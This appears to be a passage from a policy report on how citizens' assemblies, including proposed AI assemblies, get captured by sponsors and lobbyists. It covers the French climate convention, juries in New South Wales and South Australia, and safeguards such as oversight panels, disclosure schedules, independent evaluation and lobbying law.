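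Ministries, lobbyists and members then negotiated for months. The climate bill of February 2021 contained fewer than half of the proposals, according to the German broadcaster DW. William Aucant, a member of the convention, told DW that the government "just picked what they wanted". A planned referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

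The government had also changed many of the proposals it kept. The flight and packaging examples below come from *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, which Foulon and Delage wrote for the consultancy Carbone 4. The railway example comes from Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, and the example on ecocide (severe environmental damage) comes from the news site Natura Sciences.

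| Subject | The convention's proposal | The government's version |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | Ban them where a train takes less than 4 hours | Ban them where a train takes less than 2.5 hours |
| Goods sold without packaging | Half of products by 2030, in small and large shops | A fifth of floor space by 2030, in shops over 400 m² |
| Railways | An extra €1.1 billion a year until 2027 | €4.75 billion, of which €650 million was new |
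| Ecocide | A crime | A lesser offence |

The railway figures are the easiest to misread. If the extra spending had started in 2021, it would have come to €7.7 billion by 2027. The new money in the government's package covers only about 8% of that, although the package as a whole looks like more than half.

### Two definitions of "adopted"

France carried out all four proposals in the table, but only in modified or partial form. They count as adopted under a loose definition, which includes such versions, but not under a strict one, which requires a government to carry out a proposal unchanged.

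Foulon and Delage found 18 of the 149 proposals "as is" in the May 2021 version of the bill and 26 missing altogether, with the rest partly adopted. The government therefore adopted 12% of the proposals (18/149) under the strict definition, but 83% ((149 − 26)/149) under the loose one.

Two other counts allow the same comparison. Courant's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (2021) covers the bill and executive measures. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) covers the longer-term results.

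| Count | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 47% |
| Foulon and Delage, 2021 | 12% | 83% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 71% |

The researchers agree fairly well on how much France adopted unchanged, but disagree about how far a proposal can be weakened before it counts as rejected. Courant classed 53% of the proposals as rejected, or about 79, so Foulon and Delage must have counted at least 53 of those 79 as partly adopted.

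The count also depends on which laws are included. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021) counted only the climate bill and found 46 proposals in it, or 31% of the total. But some measures went into the 2021 budget or the economic recovery plan, as a parliamentary committee told members at a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. The committee also mentioned older laws on the same subjects, some passed before the convention first met. A government can fairly say that a law passed before the convention meets a proposal, but not that it adopted the proposal by passing that law.

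The 2025 study is the best guide to what eventually happened, because it had four more years of evidence. It found that 20% of the proposals were adopted unchanged and 51% were adopted with modifications, which suggests that the convention achieved more than its disappointed members expected in 2021. Even so, the process was hardly "without filter", as promised, since four in five proposals were altered or not adopted.

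### What industry did after the convention

*Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021) describes how car makers, airlines, agrochemical firms and advertisers campaigned against the convention's proposals. Verheecke and Petitjean wrote for the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that monitors large companies and is openly hostile to this lobbying. In their account, business paid little attention to the convention until it delivered its proposals. Air France then hired a lobbying firm to deal with the convention, and the aerospace company Safran invited some convention members to visit a factory.

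Companies also had help from inside government. The civil aviation authority produced an undisclosed study estimating that a green levy on air fares would cost €3 billion and eliminate 70,000 jobs, and the industry repeated both figures widely. Critics said the study used crude methods and ignored the levy's benefits. Members had not seen the study, so they could not properly respond to its estimates.

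A motorists' association, 40 millions d'automobilistes, claimed more than 400,000 signatures for a petition against the convention's "anti-drivers measures". Automobile clubs had created the association, and corporate donations provided about two-thirds of its budget. Other opponents criticized the convention's members. The head of the main farmers' union publicly wondered whether they had written their own proposals, and commentators suggested that the lottery that selected them had not been entirely random.

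Verheecke and Petitjean conclude that the lobbying succeeded. It probably had some effect, but we can't tell how much from the timing alone, because the pandemic had just grounded most flights and ministers had their own reasons to protect jobs. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured recommendations based on incentives over those based on regulation. Industry pressure could explain this, but so could a prior dislike of regulation. The government also responded more to detailed recommendations, which suggests that members can make their proposals harder to ignore by specifying amounts, dates and the law to be changed.

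### Joining, boycotting or discrediting a forum

The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks has studied why organised interests treat some forums as useful and others as a threat. *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks, 2002) describes a citizens' jury in New South Wales, Australia, on whether buyers should pay a refundable deposit on drinks containers. Hendriks writes as an insider, having managed the research programme that included the jury.

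Drinks and packaging companies opposed deposits. They attended planning meetings but came to see the review as a conspiracy against them. They called the jury biased, and said it was pointless because their own market surveys already measured public opinion. They lobbied the state premier and the environment minister, who stood by the review. They withdrew a week before the jury met in February 2001.

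The organisers feared that hearing only one side would discredit the result, so they also barred the groups that were still willing to speak. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead. The 11 jurors were frustrated that they could not question the interested parties. They still took commercial concerns into account in their recommendations, and many of the jurors were in business themselves. New South Wales did not start a deposit scheme until December 2017.

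By leaving, the companies had removed their opponents too. An organiser can prevent a boycott from having this effect by announcing beforehand that the remaining witnesses will speak, that an independent specialist will present the absent party's published case, and that members will know who declined to come. This would work less well with an AI developer whose evidence is private. But a developer that withholds its evidence from a forum should not be able to use it later in a private meeting with the minister to defeat the recommendations.

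Hendriks (2006), in *When the forum meets interest politics*, compared four cases and found that interest groups' responses to forums ranged from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a forum when they had something to gain from arguing in public. A company that already has access to the minister has little to gain, but a small campaign group may have no better opportunity. Hendriks does not expect groups to give up their interests. According to its publisher's page, Hendriks's book *The Politics of Public Deliberation* calls for "strategic deliberators", advocates who follow a forum's rules because it serves their aims.

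Criticism of a forum can also be correct. Courant sympathised with the French convention but reported that one ministry representative had 50 minutes to address the members while a speaker from a think tank that favoured lower economic growth had five. Most members also voted on measures that their own working group had not examined. To separate valid criticism from an attempt to discredit an unwelcome result, it helps to ask whether the critic raised the complaint before the result was known and whether it would apply equally if the vote had gone the other way.

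### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In 2016 the government of South Australia was considering whether to earn money by storing other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission had recommended pursuing the idea, and Premier Jay Weatherill's government put it to a jury of about 350 people. Jurors could say no, because the government asked them "under what circumstances, if any", the state could pursue the opportunity (World Nuclear News, *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*).

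Two-thirds of the South Australian citizens' jury rejected the nuclear waste plan under any circumstances, and one-third would have supported pursuing it under certain conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Some opponents later put the majority at 70%, but the jury's own report gives two-thirds. With 350 jurors, that is about 233 against the plan and 117 open to it. About 58 jurors would have had to switch sides to remove the majority, so a handful of planted jurors could not have produced it.

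Both camps complained about the process. In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, written for an anti-nuclear publication, Jim Green called the jury part of an attempt to manufacture support and said the royal commission's membership had been strongly pro-nuclear. World Nuclear News, which the nuclear industry's trade association runs, complained that the jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. It published this before the final weekend, so the complaint is more credible than one made only after the defeat. But every assembly depends on people accepting an invitation, and the complaint does not show that opponents accepted more often.

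The jury heard more than 100 witnesses, including industry, environmental, economic and safety specialists and Aboriginal representatives. Over three weekends, that comes to about 17 a day, so no juror can have questioned many of them for long, and an auditor should ask which jurors heard whom. The jurors gave reasons that a sponsor wanting approval would not have chosen: too little information to support a yes, a lack of Aboriginal consent, and doubts about the economic case.

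According to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016), Weatherill first said that the debate was not over. He then proposed a referendum but lacked the votes in the upper house to hold one. The jury helped to end the plan, but so did the opposition Liberals, who came out against it in the week after the verdict. The head of the state's main business group said that the Liberals and the jury had killed it between them. By mid-2017 Weatherill was also calling it dead, according to an article reposted on the activist website linksunten.

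A sponsor's preference does not determine the result. In France, too, members declined to back a national carbon tax, although Macron and most of the experts who spoke to them favoured one. In both cases, members were asked a question that allowed them to refuse and could hear from people who disagreed with the government.

### Why should anyone else accept the result?

Weatherill's referendum looked like a way to bypass the jury, but there is a serious argument for asking all voters. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving mini-publics, such as citizens' juries, the power to decide would make a democracy less legitimate.

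Lafont argues that the better a mini-public works, the further its conclusions may move from what the public thinks, because its members learn, discuss and often change their minds while everyone else stays as they were. If those conclusions become law, people must obey a decision they had no part in, made by members they did not choose and cannot vote out. Choosing members who resemble the population does not solve this problem. A voter may find that the member most like them voted the other way, or changed sides for reasons the voter would reject. Lafont says this arrangement would require "blind deference" from the public, but she supports using mini-publics to inform public debate rather than replace it.

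Landemore, who wants a global assembly on AI, replies that people chosen by lot can be representatives in their own right, because everyone has an equal chance of serving. Elected legislators are also a small group that makes rules for everyone else. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, compares this idea of "citizen-representatives" to the populist belief that a leader can embody the people. In both cases, someone claims to speak for the public because of who they are, and people who disagree have no obvious way to hold them to account.

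James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, accepts that most people have not thought a question through as participants have. He sees this as the reason to hold a poll, which shows what the public would think under better conditions. In the longer term, he wants to extend deliberation to everyone, including through a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole electorate could discuss the issues. He admits that this would be elaborate and expensive, but says that only political will is lacking. That is still a serious obstacle, and no country has yet held a Deliberation Day.

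Deference also comes in degrees. People rely on doctors and courts without checking every decision, but they can find out how a doctor qualified and read a judge's reasons. A mini-public that publishes its recruitment data, witness list, votes and reasons gives outsiders similar grounds for trust. Lafont's objection is right about binding decisions that voters cannot reverse, but it has much less force against an assembly whose advice an elected parliament must debate and answer in public.

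### How binding power changes the incentives

Suppose an AI rule would cost a company €100 million, and an attempt to capture an assembly has a 10% chance of removing the rule from the assembly's recommendations. If the government carries out one recommendation in five, as in the strict French count for 2025, the attempt is worth 10% × 20% × €100 million, or €2 million, to the company. If the recommendations are binding, it is worth €10 million.

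Binding power would also change where the company spends its money. After an advisory forum, it can lobby the ministry, as French industry did. If the ministry must follow the recommendations, the company has to influence the forum's question, recruitment, witnesses or members instead. Few past assemblies had enough power to be worth capturing, so the clean record of most of them is little reassurance.

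Even the French convention, which had no binding power, may have attracted some self-interest. Its host, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, was an advisory chamber that Macron had talked of replacing. Council members or staff held seven of the 15 seats on the convention's governance committee. The convention's final report proposed strengthening the council, although this had no direct connection with emissions.

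Giving a forum real power also has benefits. Companies could no longer risk boycotting it, and governments would have more reason to pay for proper audits. In *Institutionalizing Deliberative Mini-Publics and the Politics of Strategic Use*, Marx expects making forums permanent to have a similarly mixed effect, because fixed rules would restrain open interference but move influence into less visible administrative decisions. This expectation has yet to be tested on cases.

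Guaranteeing a next step for the recommendations is a sensible compromise. Courant suggests committing to a referendum from the start, as Canadian provinces have done. This would answer much of Lafont's objection, but the sponsor would still set the rules. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported the voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed, but it failed because the government had required 60%. Most AI questions are too detailed for a referendum, so a guaranteed vote in parliament on the members' own wording would be more practical.

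### Tracking each proposal

Giraudet and other researchers who observed the French convention called for firmer commitments on how governments follow up an assembly's proposals (Giraudet 2022). Graham Smith, a researcher on the 2025 count, also blamed weak follow-up in an interview with Missions Publiques, a company that helped run the convention. A sponsor can make most of these commitments before recruitment starts.

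#### A reasoned answer by a fixed date

The government should answer every proposal separately, in one of four ways:

- It accepts the proposal as written and names the law or budget that will carry it out.
- It accepts a changed version, printed beside the original, and explains the change.
- It rejects the proposal and gives its reasons and evidence.
- It needs more time, and names the person responsible and a final date.

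Three months is long enough for a first answer on most AI questions. A year's delay could make a rule about a particular kind of AI system useless, even though it might do little harm to a railway plan. If the government relies on a cost estimate, it should publish the calculation. Doing so would have exposed the French aviation study to criticism while the levy was still under discussion.

#### A tracker that the ministry does not control

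Governments can overstate how far they have carried out recommendations. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that, in the network's view, should have been in France's 2021 budget bill but were missing. The government counted them as partly or fully implemented. On a proposal to develop compostable packaging, for example, it pointed to €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste. The network campaigns for strong climate policy, so its judgements need checking too.

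The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) published a more useful table, which compared each proposal with the bill. For a proposed ban on advertising that people have not chosen to see, the table listed the government's stated grounds (freedom of expression, free enterprise and property rights), described the weaker measures in the bill, and labelled the proposal "partially implemented". Readers who disagreed with the label could see the reasons for it. An independent body should keep such a table for several years and report both the strict and the loose count. The table would also reveal selective adoption like that seen after the EU's virtual worlds panel. Companies that run their own forums could use the same format.

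#### Lobbying records while they still matter

France has had a public lobbying register since 2017. Organisations must declare their lobbying spending and number of lobbyists each year, as Transparency International France (2025) explains. But they did not have to declare their spring 2021 lobbying on the climate bill until April 2022, about eight months after the bill became law. One agency disclosed contacts with several ministries about the convention without naming its client.

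During the response period, the ministry should publish a record of every meeting, call and document concerning the recommendations within a week. Each entry should name the client, the proposal and the change requested. The same rules should apply to companies, campaign groups and other government departments. The ministry can withhold trade secrets and security details, but it should still publish the request. For example, it can report that Company A asked for the test to be voluntary without revealing anything about how the company's model works.

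#### Bringing the members back

The French members met again in February 2021, after seeing the government's bill, and rated the government's response to their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. They gave the new ecocide offence 2.7. A ministry source told Natura Sciences that the marks were no surprise and that the disagreement over ecocide had been open.

Such marks are useful but not neutral, because members had spent nine months on the proposals and many had joined an association to defend them. A sponsor could also ask a small, newly drawn group to compare each original proposal with the government's version. If that group gave low marks too, the government could not easily attribute them to the members' disappointment.

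Hendriks suggests that interest groups should also report back to the forum's members on what they learned and whether anything had changed for them. At the meeting where they do this, members with the ministry's log in front of them could ask a company why it had requested a particular change. Before the forum begins, the sponsor should set aside money for this meeting and schedule it for a date when parliament can still amend the bill.

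## Independent oversight, disclosure and penalties

A sponsor that bends its own rules will usually get away with it unless someone outside the process can see what happened and object in time. Safeguards at individual stages, such as a fair lottery or a well-prepared critic, therefore need support from people who can reject a bad question or witness list. They also need penalties for cheating and records that outsiders can check.

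### Who appoints the oversight panel

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises sponsors to let a separate team run a forum and make the final decisions about the process. Its *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* adds that, "depending on the context", a board whose members hold different views should oversee the process. The principles do not specify who should appoint this board, and governments have tried several approaches.

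In Scotland, a minister chose whom to invite to the climate assembly's stewarding group. The invitation letter of February 2020, reproduced in Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, described an unpaid group that would advise the assembly's conveners, check the evidence for balance and help to find experts. Members included representatives of small businesses, the Scottish Greens and housing associations. XRS Political Engagement Circle's *Reflecting on interacting with a government-led Climate Citizens Assembly* reports that climate activists who had campaigned for the assembly were also invited. Inviting such a mixture isn't packing the group, but a later minister could use the same power to pack it. The letter also asked members to encourage "positive commentary" about the assembly, which fits poorly with their job of scrutinising it.

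A host that plans to publish its own opinion on a subject should not choose who oversees a citizens' convention on it. In France, the president of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) appointed three unpaid "guarantors" for a 2025 convention it hosted on how children spend their time. They attended every session and received 93 formal complaints and queries, mostly from members, according to CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes*. They could only advise, though the organisers followed most of their recommendations. While the convention was under way, one of CESE's own commissions was writing an opinion on the same subject, and some of the commission's members also sat on the convention's governance committee. The guarantors thought this had probably not affected the convention, but asked for clearer rules.

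France also has a better model, which was used for a citizens' convention in Rennes. The guarantor came from the national commission for public debate, which appoints only people with no conflict of interest. The guarantor reports to both the commission and the body that asked for help (CNDP, 2024).

Oregon went further and gave citizens most of the seats on the commission that oversees its Citizens' Initiative Review. In each review, a panel of 18 to 24 voters examines a ballot measure and writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. By 2023, six of the 11 commissioners were former panellists and two were former moderators, according to FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes Elections § 250.137* (2023). The governor appointed only three, two of them on the recommendation of the Democratic and Republican leaders in the state senate. A company would find it hard to cultivate future commissioners,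 because it can't know which voters will serve on a panel and later join the commission.

An AI assembly could adapt this by adding opposed interests. AI companies might nominate two of nine members, and groups that want stricter rules another two. A research council might nominate two specialists in deliberation, and a lottery among members of past assemblies would fill the other three seats. A cross-party parliamentary committee should confirm the appointments, and no company that helps fund the assembly should have a seat.

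### What the panel can veto, and how it can fail

The panel should have to approve the question, the organiser's contract, the witness list and the wording of the ballots, but it should have no say over the recommendations.

Ballots caused problems at the French convention on the end of life in 2022–23. Members who opposed assisted dying could also vote on how it should work, and sometimes had to choose between not voting, abstaining and declaring their opposition. The guarantors found some of the results difficult or impossible to interpret. CESE's *Rapport final du Collège des garants* (2023) advised against leaving the final wording to the facilitation team alone.

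If approval takes six votes out of nine, blocking it takes four, so neither the companies nor their critics can block it alone. A unanimity rule would let a single nominee delay the question past the recruitment deadline. Deadlock is still possible with a six-vote threshold, and the rules should specify what happens then. One option is to give the members both versions of the question on the first day and let them choose, which removes most of the incentive to stall.

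An interested party could still capture the panel by ordinary means. Unpaid seats, for example, favour people whose employers pay for their time. A company's policy director attends as part of the job, whereas someone from a small charity loses a day's work. Paying members a daily fee is therefore a safeguard, although the French guarantors wrote that working unpaid was supposed to support their independence.

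Late appointment is another weakness. The 2025 guarantors asked that their successors start as soon as the government commissions a convention, so that they can observe steps such as the selection of members. Confusion about roles also helps whoever is best organised, and a tired panel is likely to approve a finished witness list that arrives the night before a session. The evaluation of Scotland's Climate Assembly found uncertainty about who could decide what, especially at the start, and heavy reliance on evidence advisers who gave more time than their contracts required (Scottish Government).

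Panels can also become too protective of the process they oversee. The guarantors of the end-of-life convention wrote that a minority of members had attempted "manipulations", partly through media outlets hostile to the convention, and that the procedures had withstood them. But they described neither the acts nor the people, so readers cannot tell whether this was manipulation or stubborn dissent.

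### Contact with members

Ireland has the clearest written rule on lobbying citizens' assembly members. Under the *Key Principles, Rules and Procedures* of its 2020–21 Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, any person or organisation that tried to contact a member to influence their views would lose the right to take part. Members agreed to avoid media interviews and social media posts on a topic while they were considering it, unless the chair gave permission. The *Guiding Principles* of the later Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use required speakers, advisers and contractors to disclose any role that might create a real or apparent conflict of interest.

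Automatic exclusion does not deter a company that never intended to speak, and somebody could get a rival excluded by writing to members in its name. The chair should therefore investigate before excluding anyone. Members also need a rule they can follow without fear of blame. If anyone with a stake in the subject contacts them about it, they should tell an independent officer within a day. The officer then publishes the name of the person or organisation that made the contact and what it wanted, but not the member's name. Members do not need to report ordinary talk with family and colleagues.

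Deciding how much the public should know about the members is harder. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 initially kept the identities of its 66 citizen members secret to protect them from unwanted contact. Critics said the secrecy would damage public trust in the convention, and the members then agreed to publish some details, as The Journal's *Lobby groups warned over intensive lobbying of constitutional convention* (2012) reported. The OECD prefers to identify members only at the end and with their consent, which is the safer choice for an AI assembly. In the meantime, the organiser can publish totals for the panel's ages, regions and occupations.

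Keeping table discussions private has a similar drawback. Irish assemblies streamed their plenary sessions but not their table discussions. Privacy helps nervous members speak more freely, but it also lets a facilitator steer them without outsiders seeing. Letting an evaluator hear recordings solves much of this problem. Secret ballots have fewer disadvantages. They protect members from angry employers and make votes harder to buy, since the buyer can't check how a member voted.

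### What to publish, and when

| When | What |
|---|---|
| Before recruitment | Contracts with payment dates; the organiser's other clients; every funder and amount; each draft of the question and who asked for the changes; the selection method |
| Within 14 days of receipt | Any new money or help in kind |
| Two weeks before each session | Witness list with interests; briefing material |
| Within a week | Contacts between interested parties and the sponsor, organiser, panel or members |
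| The same day | Vote totals, including proposals that failed |
| On delivery | The members' own text |
| Within six months | The evaluation; members' names if they agree |

The 14-day limit comes from Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011), which requires the commission to publish the name and address of anyone who gives it more than $100 in a year. The OECD's principles cover most of the rest, but they do not mention contracts, drafts of the question or contacts with interested parties, which are the records most likely to reveal capture before the members arrive.

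Independence can make records harder to get. When someone asked the Scottish Government about a register of interests for a citizens' assembly, it replied that it held no information because this was a matter for the assembly (Scottish Government's *Various questions concerning the Citizens’ Assembly*). The contract should therefore state who keeps each record and who must publish it.

### Independent evaluation

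The OECD defines an evaluator as independent if they have no conflict of interest on the policy issue, had no part in designing or running the forum, and do not answer to anyone who did. The body that agreed to both advise on the design of Snohomish County's AI assembly and evaluate it would fail this test, even if its work is honest.

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* recommends independent evaluation, particularly for forums that last four days or more. In the OECD's 2020 review, only 7% of processes had received an independent evaluation, while 17% had received an academic analysis and 67% had relied on members' feedback. Members can say whether a facilitator was rude, but few have attended another assembly to compare, and they won't notice the omission of a witness they didn't know about.

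The sponsor can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. In Ireland, the prime minister's department provided the money and the national research council ran the competition to choose the evaluator. The evaluator also needs to start before the first session, with access to recordings and time in the programme to survey members.

### What the law covers

Most legal tools were designed for professional lobbyists, elections or theft, and fit public deliberation badly.

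| Tool | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying register | Covers paid lobbyists who contact officials, but not written comments on the public record | Covers consultations and grassroots campaigns aimed at EU institutions; the main sanction is loss of access | Covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants, but not companies' own staff |
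| Fraud and impersonation | Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime | Mainly national criminal law; data protection law covers the use of real people's names | Fraud requires intent to gain or to cause loss in money or property; data protection law resembles the EU's |
| Paid advocacy | No general duty on paid speakers at local hearings to say so | Paid political advertising, including advertising designed to influence legislation, must name its sponsor | MPs may not act as paid advocates in Parliament; assembly witnesses have no such rule |

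Data protection law may be the most useful European tool against falsified comments. A regulator can act against a firm that used people's names and addresses without a lawful basis, and need not prove that anyone meant to steal money. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the law does not cover comments from invented people, because they contain no real person's data. In the United States, the federal law on false statements could cover invented names, but it usually would not apply to comments sent to a county or a regional air regulator, so state law would have to cover those.

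The EU's advertising rules, which have applied since October 2025, are the strongest of the three on paid campaigns. An advertisement urging people to oppose an AI law would probably have to show who paid for it. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a company paying 50 people to attend a hearing.

New American proposals deal with AI more directly. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, introduced in July, would give every federal agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments, and 60 more days to post it online (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This would help honest campaigns know the rules. Another bill would ban using AI to impersonate a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud, according to a tracker that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August. If courts read "defraud" as taking money or property, the ban might not cover false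 comments. California's two measures from 2026, on hired campaigns and on AI used to fake contact with an agency, have the gaps described earlier. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. That helps people spot automated participants in a discussion, but not letters that AI wrote and a person sent.

Much of the conduct in this field remains lawful in most places:

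- A sponsor can ask a narrow question, choose friendly witnesses and adopt only the recommendations it likes.
- A company can fund a group that agrees with it, and the group can address an assembly without mentioning the money.
- An employer can invite its staff to a hearing.

A sponsor can close some of these gaps by contract. Witnesses, contractors and funders would sign a declaration and accept set consequences for a false one: a public correction, exclusion, repayment of fees, and a bar on bidding for the next forum.

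The size of a penalty matters less if nobody is likely to be caught. Entergy stood to make about $23 million from its New Orleans power plant and paid a $5 million fine over the hired crowd. If the crowd raised the chance of approval by five percentage points, it was worth about $1.15 million to the company. If one such scheme in four is discovered, the fine has to exceed $4.6 million to make the scheme unprofitable, so $5 million was just enough. If the crowd raised the chance by ten points, the fine needed to be about twice as large. Nobody knows the real figures, but doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the fine and is often easier to arrange.

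### Should companies have a formal role?

The main argument for giving companies a formal role in the forum is their knowledge of their own systems. Companies with a formal role also have less excuse to call the forum biased afterwards, as the drinks companies did in New South Wales.

But AI companies already have many opportunities to be heard. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in the United States in 2023. They mostly recommend strengthening everyone else, through technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding and better access for civil society groups. A formal role could also give companies control if it included a say over the report.

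Oregon's law gives interested parties a role without giving them control. The sponsors of a ballot measure choose two people to argue for it, the commission chooses two opponents, and both sides normally get equal time. Each side can comment on the draft statements before the panel files them, but the panel decides whether to change anything. AI companies could have the same right to point out errors, if the organiser publishes their comments and gives critics the same chance. Oregon also bans contributions from company treasuries, unions and political committees, so the parties who argue before the panel cannot pay for it.

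### Auditing a national assembly on frontier AI

A hypothetical ministry has commissioned an assembly of 100 people, who will meet for eight days over four weekends. Three AI developers are providing €1 million of the €2.5 million budget. The contractor hopes to run the ministry's next three forums. Each evening, a language model made by one of the developers will summarise the notes from ten tables, and members will work from the summary the next morning. The auditor starts ten weeks before the first weekend and has €90,000 to spend on fixes.

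The auditor begins with the documents. The developers will pay the second half of their funding after the second weekend, if they find progress "satisfactory". An early draft of the question asked whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. After the drafters met the developers, the question became "How can the country benefit safely from frontier AI?" No minutes of that meeting exist. The contractor chooses the witnesses and plans to delete the table notes once the model has summarised them. The ministry may edit the report. Members' names will go online a month in advance. The evaluator used to work for the contractor.

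The table ranks these weaknesses by likely damage. Where the damage is similar, the one that is harder to detect comes first.

| Weakness | Likely damage | Ease of detection | Fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrowed question | Very high | Easy if drafts survive | Restore the first version | None |
| 2. Developers can withhold money | Very high | Easy | Put all the money in an independent account before recruitment | €5,000 |
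| 3. Contractor with an eye on future work picks witnesses | High | Hard | Oversight panel approves witnesses and ballots | €32,400 |
| 4. Developer's model writes the summaries | High | Hard once the notes are gone | People write them and keep the notes | €6,400 |
| 5. Ministry can edit the report | High | Easy | Publish the members' text on delivery | None |
| 6. No rule on contact with members | Moderate | Hard | Withhold names, appoint a contact officer | €8,000 |
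| 7. Evaluator with ties to the contractor | Moderate | Easy | Research council appoints another | €35,000 |

The total is €86,800, or about 3.5% of the assembly's budget. The panel's cost assumes nine people working 12 days each at €300 a day.

The summarising tool is the easiest problem to remove, because people can do the work instead. Ten tables with four discussions a day produce 40 sets of notes. At 20 minutes each, four readers can summarise them in three hours and 20 minutes. Paying each reader for four hours on eight evenings, at €50 an hour, costs €6,400. An audit of the model's accuracy might cost more, and a developer's product would still be summarising what members said.

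The auditor could also recommend returning the developers' €1 million. If the assembly costs €500,000 to set up and €500,000 per weekend, the remaining €1.5 million would pay for two weekends, or four days. That just meets the OECD's minimum, but it is very little time for such a difficult subject. The shorter assembly would be a reasonable choice if the public already distrusted the developers. Otherwise the auditor should recommend keeping the money and removing the conditions attached to it.

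With only €20,000, the auditor should make every fix except the third and seventh, for a total of €19,400. This departs from the ranking because the panel, though more important than the contact officer, costs too much. The auditor could still ask the contractor to publish the witness list early and invite objections from both camps.

Some risk remains even after all seven fixes. The contractor wants more work from the ministry and can please it through small choices that the panel never sees, such as assigning a tired facilitator to the angriest table. The developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems. A member may not disclose a phone call, and the ministry may ignore the assembly's result. The auditor could certify that no funder was able to stop the assembly, choose its question or write its text, but could not certify that the assembly was free of improper influence.

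### Do heavy safeguards deter small organisers?

The oversight panel and the evaluator in this example cost €67,400, which is 2.7% of the national assembly's budget but would be two-thirds of a town assembly's €100,000 budget. A town council may decide to hold an ordinary public hearing instead, which is much easier to pack with supporters of one side. Rules can also protect established contractors, who have the staff to fill in the forms. Strict funding rules can also prevent a review from happening. Under Oregon's law, no review takes place if the commission has not raised enough permitted money four months before an election.

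However, small forums can be easier to capture, as the lottery figures for a small county showed. The OECD accepts feedback from members and organisers in place of an outside evaluation when a short forum cannot afford one. This is sensible for a discussion of library opening hours but would be too little for a two-day panel on whether to approve a large data centre.

The level of protection should therefore depend on the stakes, whatever the size of the forum. Every organiser can publish its funders, draft questions, witnesses and votes with a few hours' work. A town facing a big decision could use an oversight panel shared by several councils.

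Little evidence compares safeguards directly, so nobody can yet say with much confidence which ones give the best value. The OECD drew its principles from features that many forums shared and from practitioners' advice, not from trials comparing forums with and without an oversight panel. Independent evaluations are also rare, which leaves researchers little to compare after forums end. A cheap experiment would give several teams of auditors the documents from the same assembly, with known faults added to some copies, and record which checks find the faults.
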